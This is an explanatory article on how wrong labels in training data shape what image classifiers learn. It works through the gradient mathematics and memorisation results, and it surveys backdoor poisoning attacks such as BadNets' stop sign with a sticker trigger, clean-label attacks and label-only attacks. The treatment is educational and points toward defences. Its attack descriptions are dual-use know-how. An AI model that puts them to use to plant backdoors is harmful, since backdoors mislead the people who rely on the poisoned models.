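# How wrong labels in training data change what a network learns and make backdoors possible

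## Labels, features and backdoors: the background

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list, such as cat, truck or stop sign. To build one, engineers collect many thousands of pictures, attach to each a *label* that names its class, and adjust a neural network (a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it) until its answers agree with the labels. Nearly every such collection contains some wrong labels. Most are accidents, and they make the classifier somewhat less accurate. Wrong labels that share a pattern can also leave the network with a *backdoor*. A network with a backdoor works normally until a certain mark, the *trigger*, appears in a picture, and then it gives an answer that an attacker chose.

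### How labels train a network

Write $x$ for an input, which for a picture is a list of pixel values, and $y$ for its label. The network's movable numbers are its *parameters*, written $\theta$. For each class the network computes a score, and it turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one; its answer is the class with the highest probability. The *loss* $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly this output fits the label. The usual choice for classification, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the label. At $p_y = 0.9$ the loss is about 0.1, and at $p_y = 0.01$ it is 4.6. Training is a search for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

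$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{\mathcal{L}(x_1, y_1, \theta) + \mathcal{L}(x_2, y_2, \theta) + \dots + \mathcal{L}(x_n, y_n, \theta)}{n}.$$

No formula yields that minimum for a neural network, so training searches for it in small steps. The *gradient* of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. *Gradient descent* moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats, usually using a small random batch of examples for each step. Each step raises the score of the given label, relative to the other classes, for the examples in the batch. The calculation doesn't use the true class, so a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" pushes the parameters towards "dog" just as a photograph of a dog would. The mislabelled photograph often pushes harder because, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry note in *Label-Consistent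 Backdoor Attacks* (2019), examples that the network currently fits badly have more influence on each update.

Over many training steps, the network acquires *features*, which are properties of the input that it represents and uses for its prediction. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), an introduction for beginners, uses the example of a network that sorts pictures into dogs, bears and humans. Having four legs is a useful feature because it counts against "human", though it cannot separate a dog from a bear. The network learns this feature without a programmer specifying it. Most pictures labelled "dog" or "bear" show four legs and pictures labelled "human" do not, so a change of parameters that makes the network respond to four legs lowers the loss. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input that one layer encodes as a direction among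 the activations of its neurons, with a number for how strongly the pattern is present. In the simplest mathematical models, a feature is just a direction in the space of inputs. The pattern does not have to make sense to a person. If every bear in the training set stood in snow, a response to snow would lower the loss too.

A network *generalises* when it is right about inputs it never trained on, so its owners test it on pictures they kept out of training. Low loss on the training set does not guarantee generalisation, because a network can also reach it by *memorisation*, which means fitting a label through features that no other example has. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, explain the difference with faces. Every face has eyes and an outline, and many share an age or pose, but some marks belong to one face alone. A network often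 has to memorise a stray wrong label, because a cat labelled "dog" lacks the features that dogs share. Networks memorise readily. Li and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs in ten classes with labels from human annotators. After 40 passes through the data, the networks predicted 99–100% of the wrong labels exactly as the annotators had written them.

### Where wrong labels come from

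*Label noise* means wrong labels that nobody introduced deliberately. Researchers usually model it in one of three ways, depending on what affects the chance of an error. Under uniform noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. Under class-dependent noise, the chance depends on the true class. For example, annotators might often label huskies as wolves but rarely label wolves as huskies. Under input-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the individual image. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) writes this as $P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y)$, the probability of the recorded label $\tilde{y}$ given both the input $x$ and its true label $y$. A blurred photo of an animal can therefore be more likely to get a wrong label than a clear photo of the same species.

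The uniform model is the mildest of these, and a short calculation shows why. Take two classes, and suppose that noise flips each label with probability $\eta$. A rule whose true error rate is $R$ disagrees with a recorded label either because the rule is right and the label is flipped, or because the rule is wrong and the label is not. The total is

$$(1-R)\,\eta + R\,(1-\eta) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,R.$$

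If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of them, and a rule that errs on a tenth of all inputs disagrees with 26%. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a survey of the theory, that the better rule disagrees with fewer labels whenever the fraction flipped, $\eta$, is below one half. Such noise mainly increases the amount of data a learner needs.

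Human labelers often mistake one class for a related one. CIFAR-100N has a hundred classes in twenty groups of five related classes, and Li and colleagues found that 35% of its wrong labels named another class from the correct group. If the errors were uniform, about 4% would.

Datasets pick up wrong labels when people save time or money on labelling. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) lists crowd workers, pictures that a search engine collects from the web, and hand-written rules that assign labels automatically as sources of error. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) adds the outputs of large language models. Crowd workers and web searches both contributed wrong labels to ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes that has been the standard benchmark for image recognition since 2012.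 In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators recheck all 50,000 of its validation images, with suggestions from several AI models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images with no object from any of the thousand classes. The original label often reflected the search query that had found the picture, and the crowd workers had little training. Some mistakes were hard for most people to spot. One "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, a near-identical American snake, which the team established by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

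Those images are for testing models, and Volkov and colleagues make no claim about the much larger training set. In CIFAR-10N, which measures wrong labels in training data, the rate depends heavily on how the labels are chosen from annotators' answers. Li and colleagues report 9.0% wrong labels for the version that combines several annotators' answers, 17.2% for one that takes a single answer per picture, and 40.2% for one that deliberately keeps the worst answer.

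### Errors that somebody chose

In *label poisoning*, someone chooses wrong labels for their effect on the trained model. In Diochnos's account, chance decides which labels are open to corruption under noise, whereas a poisoner chooses the targets and can make only a limited number of changes. In gradient descent, a mislabelled example enters the loss in the same way whatever caused the error.

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can concentrate the errors, so the reassuring calculations for uniform noise, which assume that errors fall evenly over the inputs, no longer apply. Diochnos constructs a case in which an attacker who can change fairly few labels flips most of the labels in a few selected groups of inputs and leaves the rest alone. The wrong labels outnumber the right ones in those groups, so every rule that best fits the poisoned data is badly wrong about the true classes.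 Such damage tends to show up as soon as the owner tests the model on correctly labelled inputs, whereas a backdoor is harder to notice.

### The backdoored stop sign

In the standard example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and then checks it on their own pictures. The researchers trained a baseline detector on 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning signs. For the malicious version, they added copies of training images with a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

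The network backdoored with the yellow square averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary signs, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. For the bomb and the flower, the rates were 94.2% and 93.7%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

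The averages don't show that accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow-square backdoor and to 76.3% with the bomb backdoor. A customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious, but the check would not have revealed that a sticker was the trigger.

The network had learned to detect the trigger as it would any other feature. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, where the trigger was a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in one corner, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that responded specifically to it. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer, which combines simpler patterns into complex ones, became active only when the trigger was present.

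Triggers have since become less conspicuous. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that use natural reflections, slight warping of the whole image, or a different pattern for each image. *DETOUR* (2026) uses an ordinary mug, seen from several angles, to set off a backdoor in an object detector.

### What the attacker alters

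The stop-sign attack is a *relabelling attack*, often called "dirty-label": it puts the trigger on training examples and changes their labels. Its weakness is that anyone who looks at the poisoned pictures will see stop signs labelled as speed limits. Turner and colleagues tried putting the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, so that every label stays correct. This barely worked. Even at 25% poisoning, the trigger succeeded more than half the time for only one class. The network can already predict the label "bird" from a bird's ordinary features, so learning the trigger helps it little. Their working *clean-label attack* also distorts the pictures slightly, which makes the ordinary features harder to use and the trigger more useful.

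A *label-only attack* changes labels and leaves every input as it was. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that changing labels alone can be enough to plant a response to a pattern in a network. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) points out that crowd-sourced annotation gives outsiders control over the labels but not over the pictures, so it is realistic to assume an attacker who can change only labels.

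| Attack | Training inputs | Training labels | What an inspector would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Trigger added | Changed to the attacker's class | An odd mark and a wrong label |
| Clean-label | Trigger added, picture often distorted | Left correct | A slightly odd picture with the right label |
| Label-only | Left as collected | Changed | An ordinary picture with a wrong label |

In each case the attacker still has to put the trigger on an input once the model is in use. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes backdoor poisoning as adding a pattern to the poisoned training samples and the test samples. The label-only attack doesn't quite fit this description because the attacker doesn't add the pattern to any picture in the victim's training set.

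Two numbers measure how well any of these attacks works. *Clean accuracy* is the share of normal test inputs that the model classifies correctly. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's label. If $f_\theta$ is the trained model and $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f_\theta(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}].$$

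An attacker needs both to be high, because an owner will discard a model that does badly on normal inputs. The condition at the end of the second formula comes from Turner and colleagues and excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. Abbasi and colleagues give a version without it. With ten equally common classes, that version would give an accurate model a success rate of about 10% even without a backdoor, so small differences between published rates may come from different definitions.

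### Two attacks that resemble a backdoor

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone alters at test time so that an honestly trained network misclassifies it. Stop signs are often used to demonstrate both this attack and backdoors, which makes the two easier to confuse. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) recounts how Eykholt and colleagues fooled a traffic-sign classifier with printed black-and-white stickers. The classifier was already trained, so they had to search for a pattern that would work. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the pattern and training makes the network respond to it. Gu and colleagues draw the same contrast and add that being free to choose the trigger can help the attacker make it less noticeable.

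Other poisoning attacks use no trigger and change the model's predictions on unaltered inputs. NIST distinguishes targeted poisoning, which aims at a few chosen inputs, from availability poisoning, which degrades the model's overall performance. An early availability attack fed a spam filter junk messages full of words from legitimate mail, which made it block legitimate mail. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that changing labels easily produces such effects. This happens because a network trained on wrong answers for a certain kind of input tends to repeat them.

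A backdoored network still classifies an ordinary stop sign correctly. The wrong labels have changed how it responds to the trigger but left most of what it learned about signs in place. In a label-only attack, this happens even though no training picture contains the trigger. How can labels, alone or together with a small pattern, change what a network responds to?

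## What one wrong label does to the gradient

A network with one layer of weights and two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, is enough to show how a label affects the weight on a feature. This network, called a *linear classifier*, multiplies each number in the input $x$ by a weight and adds the products to get a score, $f = w \cdot x$. It answers $+1$ when the score is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. Training changes only the weights $w$.

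The sigmoid function, $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, turns the score into a probability. Class $+1$ gets the probability $\sigma(f)$ and class $-1$ gets the rest, which equals $\sigma(-f)$. Write $y$ for an example's true class and $\tilde{y}$ for its recorded label. Cross-entropy then takes a form known as logistic loss:

$$\ell = -\ln \sigma(\tilde{y} f) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-\tilde{y} f}\right), \qquad \nabla_w \ell = -\,\tilde{y}\,\sigma(-\tilde{y} f)\,x.$$

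Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so each example adds a small multiple of $\tilde{y}\,\sigma(-\tilde{y}f)\,x$ to the weights. The factor $\sigma(-\tilde{y}f)$ is the probability the classifier currently gives to the opposite of the recorded label. It is close to 0 when the classifier already fits the example, and close to 1 when the classifier confidently predicts the opposite label.

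Suppose inputs contain only the signal, the feature that carries the true class. Inputs of class $+1$ equal a fixed vector $\mu$ and inputs of class $-1$ equal $-\mu$, so $x = y\mu$. Let the *margin* $m = w \cdot \mu$ be the score in favour of the true class. A correctly labelled example of either class adds a multiple of $\sigma(-m)\,\mu$ to the weights. A mislabelled example adds a multiple of $-\sigma(m)\,\mu$, which moves the weights against the signal, and moves them further the better the classifier has learned the signal.

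### The effect of a flip does not depend on the weights

For an input $x$ with the label $+1$, the gradient is $-\sigma(-f)\,x$. With the label $-1$ it is $\sigma(f)\,x$. The difference is

$$\sigma(f)\,x + \sigma(-f)\,x = x,$$

because the two probabilities add up to one. A flip from $-1$ to $+1$ changes the gradient by $-x$. The size of the change is the same for an untrained classifier and for a confident one. What differs is the push that the flip replaces. An untrained classifier trades a push of $0.5x$ in one direction for $0.5x$ in the other. A classifier that is 99% sure of the true class trades a push of $0.01x$ for one of $0.99x$ the opposite way.

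*Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) traces this kind of regularity to the shape of the loss. For any number $z$, $\ln(1+e^{-z}) - \ln(1+e^{z}) = -z$, so flipping a label changes the logistic loss by an amount that is linear in the score. The same is true of the squared loss, but not of the standard hinge loss. Patrini and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier and a loss of this kind, the labels affect the training objective only through one vector, the average of $\tilde{y}x$ over the training set. Each flip moves that average by $2x/n$, up to sign, so someone who can change only labels influences training only by choosing which inputs shift the average.

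### A thousand examples and one feature

If 5% of 1,000 such examples have flipped labels, the combined push along $\mu$ is $950\,\sigma(-m) - 50\,\sigma(m)$. Training starts from $w = 0$, where every example has a weight of one half.

| Margin $m$ | Push along $\mu$ from 950 correct labels | Push against $\mu$ from 50 wrong labels | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 475 | 25 | +450 |
| 1 | 255 | 37 | +219 |
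| 2 | 113 | 44 | +69 |
| 2.94 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 17 | 49 | −32 |

As the margin grows, the correct examples fade and the wrong ones gain. If $\varphi$ is the share of flipped labels, the pushes balance when $(1-\varphi)\,\sigma(-m) = \varphi\,\sigma(m)$. Since $\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m) = e^m$, this happens at

$$m = \ln\frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi},$$

which for 5% is $\ln 19$, or about 2.94. The classifier then gives the true class a probability of 95%, exactly the share of labels that are correct. It still puts all 1,000 inputs in their true class, including the 50 with wrong labels, so the flips have cost it confidence and no accuracy. With 20% of labels flipped, the balance falls to 1.39. At one half it reaches zero, and beyond that the classifier learns the feature backwards.

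Without flips, every push points along $\mu$, so the pushes never balance. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when a linear classifier can fit every label, no finite weights minimise the logistic loss. The weights keep growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. In the one-feature example, each further unit of margin multiplies the total number of steps by about 2.7. The 50 flips stop this growth because they give identical inputs opposite labels, which no $w$ can fit.

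The shift of weight from correct to wrong examples also occurs when inputs vary. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a linear classifier on two clouds of points in many dimensions. Early in training, the factors on correctly labelled examples shrink while those on mislabelled examples grow. The loss of confidence is also fairly general. *Robust Neural Network Classification via Double Regularization* (2021) proves that wrong labels make logistic regression with a single input variable underestimate the variable's true coefficient, provided that the chance of an error depends only on the true class.

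Accuracy stays the same in the worked example only because every input has the same amount of signal. *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011) gives a counterexample with three points on a line. The points at 5 and 10 belong to class $-1$, the point at 11 belongs to class $+1$, and training can adjust only the classifier's threshold. With correct labels, the threshold settles at 10.51, which classifies all three points correctly. If each label is wrong with probability 0.3, the same calculation puts the threshold at about 9.86, which misclassifies the point at 10. The threshold shifts because the point at 5 is so far away that it has almost no effect on the gradient when its label is correct, but nearly the maximum effect when its label is wrong.

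A similar ceiling on confidence appears in real networks too small to fit their wrong labels. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks of different widths on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. They replaced some training answers with random wrong ones. The small networks often predicted the true answer even for examples with a wrong label, but with lowered probabilities. Larger networks fitted the wrong answers and were also more confident on test questions. The one-feature model cannot do both, so the larger networks must have used something besides the rule.

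### Private patterns give the error somewhere else to go

Real inputs contain more than the signal. Add to each example a private pattern $\xi_i$, which no other example shares and which has no connection with the class, so that $x_i = y_i\mu + \xi_i$. The push from example $i$ now has two parts:

$$\sigma(-\tilde{y}_i f_i)\,\big(\,y_i\tilde{y}_i\,\mu \;+\; \tilde{y}_i\,\xi_i\,\big).$$

For a mislabelled example, $y_i\tilde{y}_i = -1$, and the first part still works against the signal. The second part makes the classifier associate the private pattern with the recorded label. Random patterns in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the second part hardly affects the score of any other example.

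Let $\rho_i = \tilde{y}_i\, w \cdot \xi_i$ be the support that the private pattern gives to the recorded label. If we ignore the small overlap between $\xi_i$ and $\mu$, the score in favour of a wrong label is $\rho_i - m$. Once $\rho_i$ exceeds $m$, the classifier outputs the wrong label for this example. Private support also lowers the example's weight from $\sigma(m)$ to $\sigma(m - \rho_i)$. At the old balance of $m = 2.94$, private support of 6 for each of the 50 wrong labels would cut their combined push against $\mu$ from 47.5 to about 2.2. The margin can then grow past 2.94. Correct examples also have private patterns, which reduce their push along $\mu$ and offset part of this gain.

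Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, work out how well a linear classifier can do this. They compare the irrelevant input variables to slack variables, which absorb constraint violations in optimisation. In their simulation, each of 100 examples had 100 variables that each matched the true class 70% of the time, and up to 2,900 that were coin tosses. They flipped 5% of the labels. The classifier fitted every training label, right or wrong, in all 500 repetitions at each setting. As they added irrelevant variables, test error fell and then rose.

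They also prove that, with enough dimensions relative to the number of examples and a strong enough signal for that many dimensions, the classifier disagrees with fresh noisy labels at a rate not much above $\varphi$, which is about the best possible. This holds even if an adversary chooses which labels to flip, as long as the share flipped stays below a small constant. But the bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the training inputs. A backdoored model can do well on those too, so the bound does not rule out backdoors created by label poisoning.

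### The two terms in a network

The same split appears in a network with a hidden layer. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, analyse a two-layer network whose inputs consist of two patches, one with $y_i\mu$ and the other with $\xi_i$. The network has $K$ filters for each class. A filter is a weight vector $w_{j,r}$, where $j = \pm 1$ is the class that it supports and $r$ numbers the filters within the class. It responds to a patch only if its product with the patch is positive. Write $g_i = \sigma(-\tilde{y}_i f_i)$ for the weight of example $i$, $\epsilon$ for the step size, and $a(\cdot)$ for a switch that is 1 when the filter responds and 0 when it does not. In this notation, their equation for one step of gradient descent is

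$$w_{j,r} \leftarrow w_{j,r} + \frac{\epsilon}{nK}\sum_{i} g_i\, a(w_{j,r}\!\cdot\xi_i)\; j\,\tilde{y}_i\,\xi_i \;+\; \frac{\epsilon}{nK}\sum_{i} g_i\, a(w_{j,r}\!\cdot y_i\mu)\; j\,y_i\tilde{y}_i\,\mu.$$

The true class $y_i$ affects the direction of only the $\mu$ term. That term contains the product $y_i\tilde{y}_i$, so correctly labelled examples add to the signal and mislabelled ones subtract from it. The direction of the $\xi$ term depends on the recorded label $\tilde{y}_i$, whether or not that label is correct.

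Since every step adds multiples of $\mu$ and of the private patterns, each filter is always its starting value plus a combination of these vectors:

$$w_{j,r} = w_{j,r}^{(0)} + j\,\gamma_{j,r}\,\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_{j,r,i}\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}.$$

The *signal coefficient* $\gamma$ measures how much the filter has learned of the signal, and each *noise coefficient* $\rho_i$ measures how much it has learned of one example's private pattern. If a filter supports an example's recorded label, its noise coefficient for that example can only grow. The signal coefficient can fall when the mislabelled examples outweigh the correct ones, but Han and colleagues prove that it stays positive, for much the same reason that the one-feature example settles at a balance. As $\gamma$ falls, the weights of the two groups get closer, until the correct majority outweighs the mislabelled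 examples again.

Apart from a small error, the network's score for a correct label is the average of $\gamma + \rho_i$ over the relevant filters. For a wrong label, it is an average of $\rho_i$ minus an average of $\gamma$. The network therefore outputs the wrong label only if what it has learned about the private pattern outweighs what it has learned about the signal.

How soon that can happen depends on the lengths of the two vectors and on the number of examples that share the signal. In one experiment, Han and colleagues used 100 examples, each with a 10% chance of a flipped label, a signal of length 20, and private patterns with 2,000 random entries. A private pattern's squared length is about 2,000, five times the signal's 400. But each pattern gets a push from only one example, while the signal gets a net push from about 80 (90 correct minus 10 wrong). For a linear classifier with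 these numbers, the signal coefficient would at first grow about 16 times as fast as any noise coefficient. The signal coefficient also led at first in the network, but the noise coefficients of the mislabelled examples later overtook it, as the next section describes in detail.

### More than two classes

With many classes, a linear classifier has one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$. The softmax function turns the scores $w_c \cdot x$ into probabilities $p_c$. Liu and colleagues write out the gradient. For one example it is

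$$\nabla_{w_c}\ell = x\,(p_c - \tilde{y}_c),$$

where $\tilde{y}_c$ is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for all the others. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a husky the probabilities 0.7 for husky, 0.2 for wolf and 0.1 for truck. With the label "husky", one step moves the three weight vectors by $+0.3x$, $-0.2x$ and $-0.1x$, times the step size. With the label "wolf", the moves are $-0.7x$, $+0.8x$ and $-0.1x$. The flip has taken $x$ away from the husky weights, added $x$ to the wolf weights and left the truck weights alone. The probabilities cancel in this comparison, so the result holds for any weights, as it does with two classes.

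Where the wrong labels go therefore matters as much as how many there are. Uniform flips spread the added $x$ over all the other classes. Flips from husky to wolf concentrate it on one. If the classifier can use only class signals and cannot memorise, its probabilities settle at the label frequencies, as before. The margin between the true class and an impostor class then has the following ceiling in a ten-class problem:

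| Share of the class's labels flipped | All flips go to one class | Flips spread over nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 5.14 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 3.58 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 2.60 |
| 60% | −0.41 | 1.79 |

If 60% of husky pictures are labeled "wolf", the classifier learns to classify huskies as wolves. It still classifies them correctly if the same number of errors is spread evenly across the other classes, because "husky" remains the most common label on pictures of huskies. Human errors fall between these cases, since annotators tend to confuse related classes.

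One-way flips also damage particular features. Huskies and wolves share a set of features $c$ (fur, four legs), and each has some of its own, $s_h$ and $s_w$. Take 100 pictures of each and start from equal weights. With correct labels, the first step moves the husky weights relative to the wolf weights in the direction

$$100(c + s_h) - 100(c + s_w) = 100\,s_h - 100\,s_w.$$

The shared features cancel, leaving only those that distinguish the two animals. If 20 huskies are labelled "wolf", the direction becomes $60\,s_h - 100\,s_w - 40\,c$. The push for the husky's own features drops by two fifths, and shared features such as fur and four legs start to count as evidence for "wolf". Spreading those 20 labels evenly over nine other classes would send only about two to "wolf" and leave the push for $s_h$ at about 78. An attacker who relabels stop signs as speed-limit signs concentrates the errors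 in one class, although much of the push can go to a trigger that the relabelled pictures share.

### Why "against the feature" holds only locally in deep networks

In a linear classifier, the direction $x$ is fixed throughout training, but a deep network computes its own features, which change with its parameters. Liu and colleagues show that the label still enters the gradient only through the difference $p - \tilde{y}$, now multiplied by the derivatives of the network's scores with respect to its parameters. With two classes and a score $f_\theta(x)$, flipping a label from $+1$ to $-1$ changes the gradient by exactly $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$. This vector depends on the current parameters $\theta$, so the same flip can have a different effect later in training. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove the corresponding result for the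 preference labels used to train language models.

In a network with a single hidden unit, the effect of a flipped label on that unit depends on how the output uses it. Let the unit compute $u \cdot x$ and let the output multiply it by a number $b$, so that $f = b\,(u \cdot x)$. Flipping a label from $+1$ to $-1$ changes the step on $u$ by $-b\,x$, times the step size. If $b$ is positive, the flip makes the unit respond less to $x$, as in the linear case. If $b$ is negative, the flip makes the unit respond *more* to $x$, because a stronger response then lowers the score. If $b$ is zero, the flip has no immediate effect on the unit. In all three cases, a small enough step lowers the score relative to what the correct label would have produced.

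The linear account stays accurate throughout training in the lazy regime, where a very wide network with large initial weights barely changes its features. Han and colleagues note that researchers consider this regime undesirable in practice. Their analysis goes beyond it, but covers only random label flips and a two-layer network.

Measurements in a deeper network also show opposing pushes. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 photographs, 10% of which had random wrong labels. They added up the gradients of the correct and the mislabelled examples separately. The mislabelled tenth produced about as large a gradient as all the other examples together. In the one-feature model, the two totals are also equal at the balance, where each wrong label would push nine times as hard as each correct one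 if 10% of the labels were wrong. The two gradients in the deeper network also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is $-1$ for exactly opposite vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below $-0.75$ in every layer for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels.

Some of this opposition would arise however the data were divided, because the gradients of any two groups must cancel near a point where the total gradient is zero. Evidence from the start of training is more telling, because the total is still far from zero. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) cites a 2023 result that the gradients of correct and mislabelled examples already have negative cosine similarity at the start of training. Maini and colleagues add that measurements over whole layers cannot show whether the two groups' gradients also oppose each other within individual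 neurons.

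## When a network memorises wrong labels

A large network can fit almost any labels, even labels unrelated to the inputs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every CIFAR-10 training picture a random class, then trained standard image networks with their usual settings. A small Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random labels but scored 9.8% on test pictures, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% on its training set, but scored 85.8% on the test pictures. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from a thousand classes.

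Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than usual, although Zhang and colleagues had expected it to stall or slow down sharply. The loss fell slowly at first, then quickly once the network had gone through the data several times. This was possible because each picture kept the same random label on every pass. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

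Standard methods for preventing overfitting did not always stop networks from memorising random labels. Even with these methods, the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels. A smaller network, AlexNet, failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels once training included weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment counts against one traditional explanation for why networks generalise, which is that training can only reach fairly simple rules. If that were true, networks trained on random labels would have a high training error, and they don't. The experiment does not show how much networks memorise when most labels are right, or what they learn first.

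In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of memorisation on real data. They trained a network on handwritten digits 100 times, for a single pass each time, from different random starting weights. The network got some digits right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When the researchers replaced the digits with random pixels, the examples differed in difficulty only about as much as chance would produce. Examples should all be about equally hard for a network that memorises each one separately, so the consistently easy digits suggest that the network learned patterns that many digits share.

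When a dataset mixes correct and wrong labels, a network's accuracy on held-out data is already high early in training. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), this happens because early gradients from mislabelled examples point in inconsistent directions and largely cancel, while the gradients for a pattern shared by a class add up. Arpit and colleagues also found that tuning dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could hinder memorisation without hurting accuracy on real data.

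### A theorem with two stages

Han and colleagues, in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, prove that learning happens in this order in the two-layer network from the previous section, where one patch of each input holds the signal $y\mu$ and the other a private pattern $\xi$. Their main condition concerns the quantity

$$n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{n\,\|\mu\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2\, d},$$

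where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ is the number of entries in a private pattern and $\sigma_\xi$ is their standard deviation. The denominator is roughly a private pattern's squared length. The ratio therefore compares the push that all the examples together can give the signal with the push that one example gives its own pattern. It has to stay of constant order, which means that it neither vanishes nor grows without limit as the problem gets larger. The chance of a flipped label must be a constant below one half in each class. The dimension $d$ must also exceed $n^2$ by some logarithmic factors, so that private patterns barely overlap, and training must start from small weights and take small steps.

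Under these conditions, every signal coefficient is larger than every noise coefficient at some step $T_1$. The network then puts every training example in its true class, including the mislabelled ones. If training continues, the loss eventually falls below any level chosen in advance. At that point the network still classifies the correctly labelled examples correctly. But for a group of mislabelled examples that makes up a constant share of the training set, the average noise coefficient now exceeds the average signal coefficient, and the network outputs the wrong label.

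The reversal comes from the weights $\sigma(-\tilde{y}f)$ in the gradient equation. In a linear classifier with the numbers from Han and colleagues' experiment, the signal coefficient initially grows about 16 times as fast as any noise coefficient. By the time the margin reaches $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, each of the 90 correct examples has a weight of about 0.1 and each of the 10 mislabelled ones about 0.9, neglecting the small contribution of the private patterns. The two groups' contributions to the signal's gradient then cancel, since $90 \times 0.1 = 10 \times 0.9$. But the noise coefficient of each mislabelled example is growing faster than at the start, when the example's weight was only 0.5.

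The cost appears in the test error, which at the end of training is at least

$$0.5\,\min\{\tau_+, \tau_-\},$$

where $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ are the chances of a flipped label in the two classes. With 10% flips in both, at least 5% of test inputs come out wrong, even though the network has learned the signal. This bound depends on an unusual choice of test inputs. Each one contains a private pattern copied from a random training example, with some fresh noise added. Han and colleagues use the copies to represent features that recur in real data without having any connection to the class. If a test input contains the pattern of a mislabelled example, the network may respond to it with the memorised wrong label. The theorem does not give the same lower bound for inputs whose private patterns are entirely new.

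### Early stopping and the small-loss rule

Stopping at $T_1$ avoids most of this damage. Han and colleagues prove that the test error at that step is at most $\exp(-d/(C'n))$ for some constant $C'$, which is tiny when $d$ is larger than $n^2$. Nobody can calculate $T_1$ for a real network, because it depends on the unknown data distribution and on the details of training. In practice, engineers track accuracy on held-out data during training and keep the version of the network with the highest accuracy.

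The theorem also supports the *small-loss rule*, which treats examples with a low loss as probably correctly labelled. At $T_1$, the network predicts the true class for every training example. With two classes, a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ means that the network gives the recorded label a probability of one half. Every correctly labelled example therefore has a loss of at most $\ln 2$, and every mislabelled example has a loss of at least that much. A threshold at $\ln 2$ separates the two groups at this step, but it stops working later in training because memorised wrong labels have a low loss too. A later section covers filtering by loss as a defence against planted labels.

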